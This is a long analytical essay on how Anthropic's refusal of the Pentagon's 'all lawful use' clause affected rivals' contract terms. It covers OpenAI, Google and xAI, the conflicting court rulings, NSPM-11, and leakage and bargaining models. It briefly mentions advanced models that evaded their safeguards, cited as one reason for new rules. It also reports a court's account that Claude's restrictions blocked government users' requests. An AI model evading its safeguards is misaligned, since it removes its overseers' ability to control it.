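A presidential memorandum in June made this arrangement look less secure. According to Crowell & Moring, it requires national security agencies to write contracts that ensure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" the AI they depend on. A supplier that can update its own filters at any time arguably has that power. No public document shows whether the Pentagon has since tried to change OpenAI's terms.

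The same memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons within 90 days. OpenAI says that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its limits. But in the excerpt it published, only the sentence on testing weapons gives the directive's date, January 2023. The sentence on human control cites "Department policy" without a date. An unreleased clause may tie the contract to the policy in force at signing, but under the published wording the Pentagon could argue that a new directive changes what OpenAI's models may do.

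### The March amendment

OpenAI's first version left open the kind of surveillance that worried Amodei most. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only as defined by existing law, which lets the Pentagon buy location and browsing records without a warrant. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told a critic on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, she was wrong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data with its lawyers' approval.

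On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially bought data. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. Altman admitted the company should not have rushed to announce the deal, according to AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026).

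This was an improvement on paper, because it named the loophole and closed at least part of it. Lawyers and former officials doubted that it closed the rest. The new text bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman warned that this might not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. For example, an analyst might ask the model to search millions of purchased phone records for contacts of a foreign militia. The search could produce files on thousands of Americans, and the Pentagon could say it was investigating only the militia.

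Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling such files as "surveillance". He also told The Intercept that he did not believe the promise about intelligence agencies was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral critic. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, agreed that OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract.

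At first, it was unclear whether the amendment was in force. The parties had reportedly not yet signed it on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). OpenAI later told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

### What Google and xAI agreed to

Google amended its existing contract with the Pentagon on 27 April but has not published any of the text. Most of what is publicly known comes from The Information, which relied on an anonymous source. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarised that account. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous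 weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Google's wording, "should not", usually expresses a recommendation. Under OpenAI's published clauses, the Pentagon "shall not" or "will not" do certain things, which is how contracts normally express an obligation. The reference to human oversight is also ambiguous, because it may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. On that reading, Google has no objection to mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervises it.

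Google must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" when the government asks, according to 9to5Google. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the contract as giving Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

Even less is known about xAI's terms. Officials say it accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, and no report mentions any exception. The table compares the three sets of terms for classified work.

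| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | "Shall not be intentionally used", consistent with existing law | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight | No limit reported |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight | No limit reported |
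| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Google must help adjust them on request | Unknown; removed some restrictions for GenAI.mil |
| Veto over lawful operations | None published; OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation | Expressly none | Unknown |
| Company staff involved in oversight | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | None reported | None reported |
| Public evidence | Excerpts from OpenAI; contract papers with the oversight section redacted | Press reports based on a leak | Officials' statements |

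Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google did not. He added that OpenAI had released only part of its contract, and that other clauses could undermine the published ones. He also read Google's terms as requiring it to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

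The row on staff needs similar caution. The Intercept found an entirely redacted section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February contract, and no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI. But the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one. OpenAI's embedded engineers are also there to help the military use its models, including at combat commands, so they are not purely a safeguard.

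Google can still turn down particular projects. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey voice commands, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. xAI stayed in the contest, and OpenAI took part in a limited way, by translating spoken orders into digital instructions. Two months later, Google nevertheless signed a contract that gives the Pentagon access to its models and gives Google no veto over how commanders use them.

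### The draft with "minimal refusal rates"

The disputed request for "minimal refusal rates" applied to what the papers call "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security work. The Pentagon and OpenAI say the passage came from a draft, but The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

The passage appears in a version of the contract labelled P00003, and a separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to a version with that label on 6 February, three weeks before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Even if the passage was only a draft, the Pentagon had presumably proposed it by then. The Pentagon was therefore already asking OpenAI for a more compliant model while Claude was still its main classified system.

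If OpenAI rejected the wording, as it says, it refused a contract term that month and suffered no known penalty. It did so privately and over a narrower point, which may be why the Pentagon accepted the refusal. If the signed contract does include the wording, OpenAI's later statement that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" would be hard to believe.

### Evidence that the refusal raised terms

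The dispute made it much harder for rivals to accept the Pentagon's clause without explaining themselves. Journalists and employees could ask each company whether it shared Anthropic's two red lines. OpenAI and Google both said they did, according to Axios. A Google spokesperson described a "private and public sector consensus" against such uses. If Anthropic had signed quietly, neither company would have had much reason to take a position.

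OpenAI then amended its contract in March, a change Tillipman attributes to public backlash, including the employees' joint letter and the boycott of ChatGPT, rather than to any formal legal review. Much of the backlash came from the contrast with Anthropic. The new wording on purchased data also addressed a problem that Amodei had described a few days earlier. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have made the same change that week without the dispute.

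The refusal may have improved OpenAI's bargaining position too. On 27 February the Pentagon had just announced that it would remove its most established model for classified work, and xAI's replacement had barely arrived. OpenAI could ask to run its own filters and keep its models in the cloud when the Pentagon badly wanted another supplier. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic.

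OpenAI's terms might have been fairly strict anyway. Albergotti reports that OpenAI had kept its ordinary guardrails on GenAI.mil before the punishment, and OpenAI says it had refused the low-refusal model. According to Bloomberg's source, the Pentagon had also offered Anthropic a compromise that week that included some of Anthropic's own language. Anthropic turned it down because it thought the department could set the restrictions aside whenever the department judged this necessary. OpenAI may have accepted similar terms.

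OpenAI and Anthropic never compared offers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms. So OpenAI may not have known whether it was getting more or less than Anthropic had rejected. That makes deliberate undercutting less likely, but it also means OpenAI could not have matched Anthropic's demands precisely.

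At best, this evidence shows that the refusal made one rival's terms stricter. The least restrictive terms that any rival accepted did not change, because xAI had accepted the clause with no known exceptions. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want".

### Evidence that it lowered them

In mid-February Axios reported that someone, apparently an official, had acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the Pentagon's talks with the other three companies. OpenAI and Google had not yet accepted the clause for classified work. Officials were confident that they would, but people familiar with the companies told Axios that this was far from certain. Both companies agreed within ten weeks.

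Google signed after OpenAI and seems to have obtained less. By April the Pentagon had agreements with both xAI and OpenAI, so it could be firmer with a third supplier. Google had also seen what happened to a company that refused. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to everyone, so either the Pentagon did not offer them to Google or Google did not insist on them.

However, Google might have signed much the same contract even if there had been no dispute. It had given up its weapons pledge a year earlier, and it accepted the clause for GenAI.mil before OpenAI did and also removed some restrictions from its models. On 23 February the New York Times described Google as "close" to a classified deal and OpenAI as "not close", though a defence official disputed that there was much difference between them. If Google was close to signing before the punishment, its signature is poor evidence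 that the punishment persuaded it. Google's terms may differ from OpenAI's more because of what each company asked for than because of the order in which they signed.

On the morning of 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department of War describes the permitted uses as "lawful operational use" and says that having a range of suppliers will prevent the military from becoming dependent on any one of them.

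Of the eight companies that signed the clause, only OpenAI, Google and xAI had chatbots on the Pentagon's systems that competed directly with Claude. Nvidia mainly sells chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud providers. Reflection is a start-up that had not yet released a model, as Warren pointed out. Some of these other five may have had little reason to negotiate over uses that their products could not support, so the number of signatures may make the clause look more like a settled industry standard than it is.

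The agreements also put pressure on Anthropic. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push the company to drop its objections. Every additional supplier reduced the Pentagon's need for Claude and left Anthropic more isolated, but Anthropic did not loosen its terms.

When the eight companies signed, none could know whether the courts would uphold the punishment. In August a judge ruled that one of the two designations was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting (Reuters). A supplier negotiating in April had to consider that refusing might bring a lasting ban. That risk could have led a cautious company to accept weaker conditions, but no public document shows a company giving up a condition for this reason.

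### What the unreleased contracts would settle

Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements by 20 July, including any changes proposed during the negotiations. Those proposed changes would be more useful than the final contracts. If Google's early February draft contained binding limits that were gone by April, that would be direct evidence that Google loosened its position after seeing Anthropic punished. If the drafts hardly changed, the dispute probably made little difference to it.

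She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it did not offer Anthropic. If OpenAI received binding limits that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic, the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic than to the limits. If both companies were offered the same wording, OpenAI accepted what Anthropic considered inadequate, and OpenAI's claim to have secured better protection would depend almost entirely on its filters and staff.

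Reading the redacted oversight section would help outsiders judge that claim. OpenAI's engineers may be able to suspend a use they believe violates the contract, or only to report it to their managers. The unredacted contract could also show whether the filters take precedence over the "all lawful purposes" clause. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could enforce a limit over the Pentagon's objections.

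xAI's papers are the most important for the floor. Warren asked how its February contract differed from the agreements announced in May. So far the only evidence that xAI set no conditions comes from officials and unnamed sources, who had an interest in telling Anthropic that a competitor had accepted everything. If the February contract did contain limits, and the May one dropped them, then the floor fell after the punishment and the dates would no longer clear the refusal of having contributed to it.

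## How courts, agencies and Congress turn one refusal into a rule for all

Anthropic's rivals signed with the Pentagon before any court had made a final ruling on Anthropic's punishment. Judges have since decided how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms, and officials have written new rules for every company that sells AI to the government. In this way, a refusal can affect rivals even if none of them copies it or takes the business.

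A court's reading of a law applies to other companies as well as the one that sued. A regulation or presidential order applies to every supplier, and a statute can restrict the buyer too. Any of these can give other firms more or less freedom to refuse.

A firm that sues over its refusal therefore risks other companies' freedom as well as its own. If it wins, its rivals gain a protection that they may never use, and the government can keep buying from those that don't use it. If it loses, the court will have confirmed the government's power over all of them.

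### Yahoo and the secret surveillance court

Yahoo took this gamble in 2007. A new law, the Protect America Act, let the government order internet companies to hand over the communications of people abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. This was not a costly refusal in the strict sense, because the government was demanding data rather than offering to buy a product. Yahoo also couldn't state its principle publicly, because the case was secret.

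The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo's outside lawyers, Marc Zwillinger and Jacob Sommer, later calculated that the fines would have exceeded $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second. Yahoo began handing over data in May and lost its appeal in August.

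The appeals court held that a firm may go to court to defend its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, which gave other companies one useful precedent. But it held that the government needed no warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believed to be abroad. In January 2009, the court published a censored version of the opinion that omitted Yahoo's name.

When the court papers came out in 2014, The Washington Post reported that officials had used the ruling to convince other technology companies that the demands were constitutional. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected the data through a programme called Prism. A leaked NSA slide shows that Google joined in January 2009, Facebook that June and Apple in October 2012.

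Those dates fit the Post's account, but Microsoft joined in September 2007, before the courts ruled on Yahoo's challenge. Congress also replaced the 2007 law in July 2008, so the companies that joined later received orders under a new statute and might have obeyed them even without the ruling. The ruling probably spared the government some arguments and perhaps some lawsuits, but whether it changed which companies eventually complied is less clear.

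### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's formal decision against Anthropic on 3 March 2026 rested on two laws (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The first, Section 3252 of the US military code, arose from concern in 2010 about attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives agencies a similar power. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to an exclusion under FASCSA, so Anthropic sued there and in California on the same day.

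| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, 25 September |

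### The California ruling

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that three actions were unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment: President Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company, and the formal designation.

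Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment without the speech, and it argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was reason enough.

Lin disagreed, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Officials raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed the company about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

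The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read the law as covering hidden sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

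The Pentagon had broken its own procedures too. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Nothing in the record explained why milder measures would not work. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before being punished. She rejected outright only the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

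She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, and that the intended audience was presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors". If she was right, the government meant the punishment to influence what rivals would accept, though this doesn't prove it succeeded.

Lin's ruling protects those rivals only from punishment beyond the loss of a contract. She called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so a firm that refuses can still lose the contract and everything that might have followed from it.

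### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already taken a different view in April, when it declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

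In September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and relied on dictionary meanings of two words in FASCSA. To "manipulate" something is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the majority considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its reasons. On this reading, a supplier that openly forbids a use of its product can pose the same legal risk as a spy who secretly disables that use.

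The majority found evidence of that risk in Claude's behaviour. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that there had been a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad.

Lin had given little weight to what were apparently some of the same incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

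The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It considered weighing the risks of a new technology a job for the president and the defence secretary.

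Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as a law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own record also contradicts the majority's interpretation.

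Both readings have some support in the text. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests Congress had hostile acts in mind. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary". The majority's reading is possible, but it lets the Pentagon declare any ordinary disagreement over licensing terms a security threat.

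### What the government may do now

The rulings can both be in force because they concern different laws.

| Government action | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Lawful |
| The Pentagon excludes Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them, under FASCSA | Lawful |
| The Pentagon does the same under section 3252 | Unlawful |
| Agencies carry out the president's order to drop Anthropic | Unlawful |
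| The Pentagon bars its contractors from all business with Anthropic | Unlawful, and the government concedes that no statute allowed it |

Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for work outside their Pentagon contracts, while the Pentagon keeps it out of its own supply chain. By April, while Lin's temporary injunction was in force, the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

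Neither ruling is secure. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the government. Granting the petition would normally cancel the September judgment until the full court decided.

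The government appealed Lin's temporary injunction in April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so judges in California may still have to decide whether they find that court's reasoning persuasive.

### What a rival's lawyer would advise

Suppose, with invented sums, that refusing loses a company a $100 million sale, and that the government adds a punishment costing it $500 million if the courts allow it. Bettors first gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court, which would make the average cost of refusing $240 million. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling raised that chance to 90%, the average cost would be $550 million.

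The lawyer would probably tell the company to turn down particular projects, as Google did with the drone-swarm contest, instead of asking for exceptions in a general contract. A firm that stays out of a project has no product in it for the Pentagon to call a risk.

Contractors also have good reason to keep quiet about their refusals. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that they may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Michael's memorandum had listed Anthropic's behaviour "through the press" as one reason its risk level rose. But Anthropic won in California largely because it had spoken publicly, and a firm that objected only in private would find it harder to claim that the government was punishing its speech. That argument did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, the only court that hears challenges under FASCSA. If companies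 refuse in private, their rivals will have fewer examples to follow.

Anthropic set contractual limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude but could not enforce them once the model was installed. OpenAI controls its own filters, so it has more power than Anthropic had to "deny" the Pentagon a use. The Pentagon accepted those filters and has no obvious reason to challenge them now. But if it later decided they were unreasonable, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to OpenAI as well.

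Google's reported terms look safer because they require Google to help adjust its filters on request. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend a contract closer to Google's than to OpenAI's, even to a company that shares Anthropic's objections. Typical terms would then loosen without any firm changing its position on surveillance or weapons.

Contractors that merely use Claude have a separate worry. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, lists assurances that the Justice Department gave in the California case, including that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and as a general tool for writing software for a national security system. But those assurances concerned section 3252, and the surviving exclusion rests on FASCSA. Lawyers at Blank Rome now advise contractors to consider dropping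 Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Competitors also have reason to want the September ruling overturned, because a firm that is content with the current terms may still want to be free to refuse future ones. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit even though both companies had accepted, or soon would accept, the Pentagon's clause.

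### New rules for every supplier

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, covers the national security agencies and all their AI suppliers. It forbids using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026).

That is much weaker than Anthropic's red line on surveillance, though it sounds similar. Using AI to search records that the government has legally bought is not "unlawful" unless a law forbids it, so the memorandum allows the searches that worried Amodei if officials have authorised them.

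The part about contracts is more likely to change suppliers' behaviour. It lets the government end contracts over a repeated "pattern of conduct". A single disagreement would presumably not count, but a company that insists on the same exception in every contract might establish such a pattern. Both this provision and the rule against suppliers disabling or degrading AI that agencies depend on apply to firms that had no part in the dispute.

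The next president can withdraw a memorandum but not a statute. A memorandum also cannot override the Constitution, so if the government ended a contract to punish a company's public criticism, the company could still sue for retaliation, as Anthropic did.

NSPM-11 ordered an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive by early September. A looser directive could weaken the limits in OpenAI's contract, but a stricter one would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the AI, including xAI, which has no known limits of its own.

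Civilian agencies have moved in the opposite direction from the Pentagon, whose clause has not become the rule for the whole government. In June the General Services Administration dropped the lawful-use language from its own draft clause, so a company can still try to keep its own usage policy when it sells to, say, the Treasury.

### What Congress could change

Congress could do more than any supplier to make Anthropic's red lines a minimum standard. The Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use, so a new legal limit would narrow all of them at once. The suppliers would not have to renegotiate, and the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by switching to another company.

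In April 2024, two years before the dispute, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for one such limit, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. This would have closed much of the gap that Amodei described, whichever AI supplier an agency used, and even if it used no AI. The Senate never voted on the bill, which died at the end of that Congress.

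Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the gap but did not quickly produce a law. Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI when Google signed its deal in April 2026. In July, Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth asking for the terms of the Pentagon's agreements, but a senator in the minority party cannot force him to hand them over.

Congress had also given itself a role in designations. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. Lin counted the omission against him, but according to her order Congress had not asked for more information. Such a requirement gives a supplier little protection if legislators don't insist on it.

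### Did the refusal cause the new rules?

The evidence is strongest for NSPM-11. Klare names the dispute with Anthropic among the reasons the administration changed its approach, and the power to end contracts closely matches officials' complaints about the company. But he also cites both advanced models that had evaded their safeguards and fears about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. The administration might have issued a memorandum on AI security that summer anyway, though probably with less about suppliers that set their own conditions.

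The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" before Anthropic publicly refused, so the refusal didn't create the demand. According to the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it would have to accept such a clause to put Claude on GenAI.mil. But Hegseth's officials had been arguing with the company about the clause for at least a month when he extended the demand to all suppliers in January.

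The D.C. Circuit's precedent is the clearest case of one refusal changing the rules for others. The court would not have ruled on this question in September if Anthropic had signed or had accepted the exclusion without suing. The government might have used FASCSA against another supplier later, but that company could have argued that no court had extended the law to an open disagreement about contract terms. The next company to refuse will not be able to make that argument unless the full court reverses the decision.

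## The market conditions that decide the direction

Google's exit from Project Maven changed little except who did the work. IBM's exit from facial recognition probably encouraged Amazon and Microsoft to tighten their terms, while three of Anthropic's competitors accepted the clause that Anthropic had rejected. Two simple models help explain why the results differ. The first estimates how much of a refused product rivals will supply instead, and the second predicts whether a particular rival will accept the disputed terms.

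### How much do rivals replace?

Economists who study climate policy have a formula for leakage, the share of withdrawn supply that other suppliers replace. When an oil company closes a productive field, the smaller supply raises the price of oil, so other producers pump more and customers use less. How much each group adjusts depends on its elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity it sells or buys when the price changes by 1%.

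Call the elasticity of rivals' supply s, and the size of the elasticity of demand d. If the company withdraws 1% of the market's oil, the price has to rise by x%, where rivals' extra production (s times x) and customers' savings (d times x) together cover the missing 1%. So x is 1/(s + d), and the part that rivals replace is:

leakage = s / (s + d)

With s = 4 and d = 0.25, the price rises by about 0.24% and rivals replace 94% of the withdrawn supply. If s is only 0.25, because rivals are already working near full capacity, the price rises by 2% and they replace 50%.

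In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive this formula and apply it to the oil market. They estimate that withdrawing a barrel cuts global emissions by roughly 40 to 50% of what that barrel would have caused. Other producers would replace the whole barrel only if customers ignored the price entirely or if producers could expand without limit at the same price, and neither is plausible for oil.

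The quality of the replacement matters as well as the quantity. If the new oil is dirtier than the old, emissions fall by less and may even rise. Likewise, refusing to supply a surveillance system prevents less harm, and may even add to it, if a less scrupulous supplier provides one instead. At 94% leakage, a refusal does more harm than good if the replacement is more than about 6% more harmful than the original, while at 50% leakage it would have to be more than twice as harmful.

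The formula also assumes that the firm would otherwise have kept selling. Prest and colleagues point out that retiring an unprofitable oil field achieves nothing, because its owner would have closed it anyway. Similarly, IBM's facial recognition business earned so little that rivals had almost nothing to replace, so any effect of IBM's exit had to come from the example it set.

Leakage can also grow over time, because new suppliers take a while to enter the market. The American Bazaar reported that small defence AI companies such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI received a surge of enquiries about contracts after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Investors who had previously shown no interest also approached them. If these companies grow, the next firm to refuse the Pentagon will be easier to replace.

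### Where one large buyer breaks the formula

Oil leakage works through a market price that thousands of buyers and sellers respond to. The Pentagon instead chooses its suppliers and tells them what terms it wants. In February 2026 its research chief, Emil Michael, was talking to all four leading American AI companies to get them to "the same baseline", according to Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026). He said the department had signed contracts with them the previous summer "without a lot of specificity". A buyer like this can ask a competitor when a firm refuses.

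A new supplier also usually takes over a whole task or none of it, so leakage for a single contract is often either 0% or 100%. A figure like 94% makes sense only as an average over many contracts. Price also has little effect on what the Pentagon buys when it thinks it needs something, which puts d close to zero. Leakage is then close to 100% as long as a capable supplier is willing to sell.

The formula's biggest limitation is that it measures quantities and leaves out terms. An oil producer can fill a gap by pumping more of the same kind of oil, but an AI company may have to give up a restriction to win the work, and must decide whether the work is worth it.

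### When does a rival sign?

Suppose a government offers a rival a contract with weak terms. The rival signs if:

V + qP > K

V is the value of the contract. P is the size of the punishment for refusing and q is the chance of suffering it, so qP is the rival's expected punishment. K is what signing would cost the rival in lost customers, departing staff and damaged reputation. The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars.

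| Situation | V | q | P | V + qP | K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has punished nobody | 200 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 250 | 300 | Refuses |
| The government punishes another firm for refusing | 200 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | Signs |
| The public also turns against firms that sign | 200 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 700 | 800 | Refuses |
| Courts limit the punishment, and there is no backlash | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 250 | 300 | Refuses |

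With K at 300 and P at 1,000, the rival signs if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 10%. A backlash that raises K to 800 raises that threshold to 60%. If courts instead cut P to 100, with K still at 300, fear of punishment alone cannot persuade the rival to sign, because even certain punishment would leave it indifferent between signing and refusing.

A refusal that ends in punishment can therefore push a rival either way. The punishment raises q, because the government has now carried out its threat. The publicity raises K, because customers and staff have learned that the clause is controversial. The rival becomes more likely to sign if its fear of punishment grows more than the backlash it expects, and more likely to refuse if the expected backlash grows more. The contract may also become more valuable, because the first firm has left business for others to take.

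Nobody could measure these quantities well in February 2026. Albergotti wrote before the deadline that a supply chain risk label could cripple Anthropic's sales to other businesses, which would have made P enormous. Courts have since struck down part of the punishment and upheld the rest. K was just as uncertain. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argued that looking trustworthy might be worth more to Anthropic than the contracts it lost, and that taking over those contracts could be a trap for OpenAI. Altman later apologised for how OpenAI's deal looked, so he probably underestimated K when he signed.

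The model matters most for firms that are nearly undecided. xAI accepted the clause for classified work before the government had punished anyone, so its K was presumably lower than V from the start. Executives who think a use is seriously wrong may have a K so high that no realistic punishment would make them sign. One capable firm with a low K can keep the industry floor low, however many others refuse.

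### Six conditions

Together, the models suggest that a refusal is more likely to tighten rivals' terms when:

- few other suppliers can do the work;
- the refusing firm's product is clearly better and expensive to replace;
- there are many buyers, none of which can punish a supplier severely;
- the refusing firm has enough other revenue to survive, so its example looks affordable;
- outsiders can see what each supplier has agreed to;
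- the rivals depend on staff and customers who object to the disputed use.

The number of substitutes matters because every one of them has to refuse for nobody to sign. Suppose each rival has an 80% chance of refusing and they decide independently. The chance that nobody signs is then 80% with one rival, 51% with three, and 21% with seven, the number of companies in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Real firms watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but adding suppliers still makes a unanimous refusal less likely.

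A technical lead gives the refusing firm bargaining power, at least for a time. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* noted that Claude's position on the classified networks gave Anthropic some leverage, and a senior official told Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

A buyer that depends heavily on one supplier has more reason to fear the next refusal. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by signing up more suppliers, so the lead that strengthened Anthropic's position in February also encouraged the Pentagon to end its dependence on the company.

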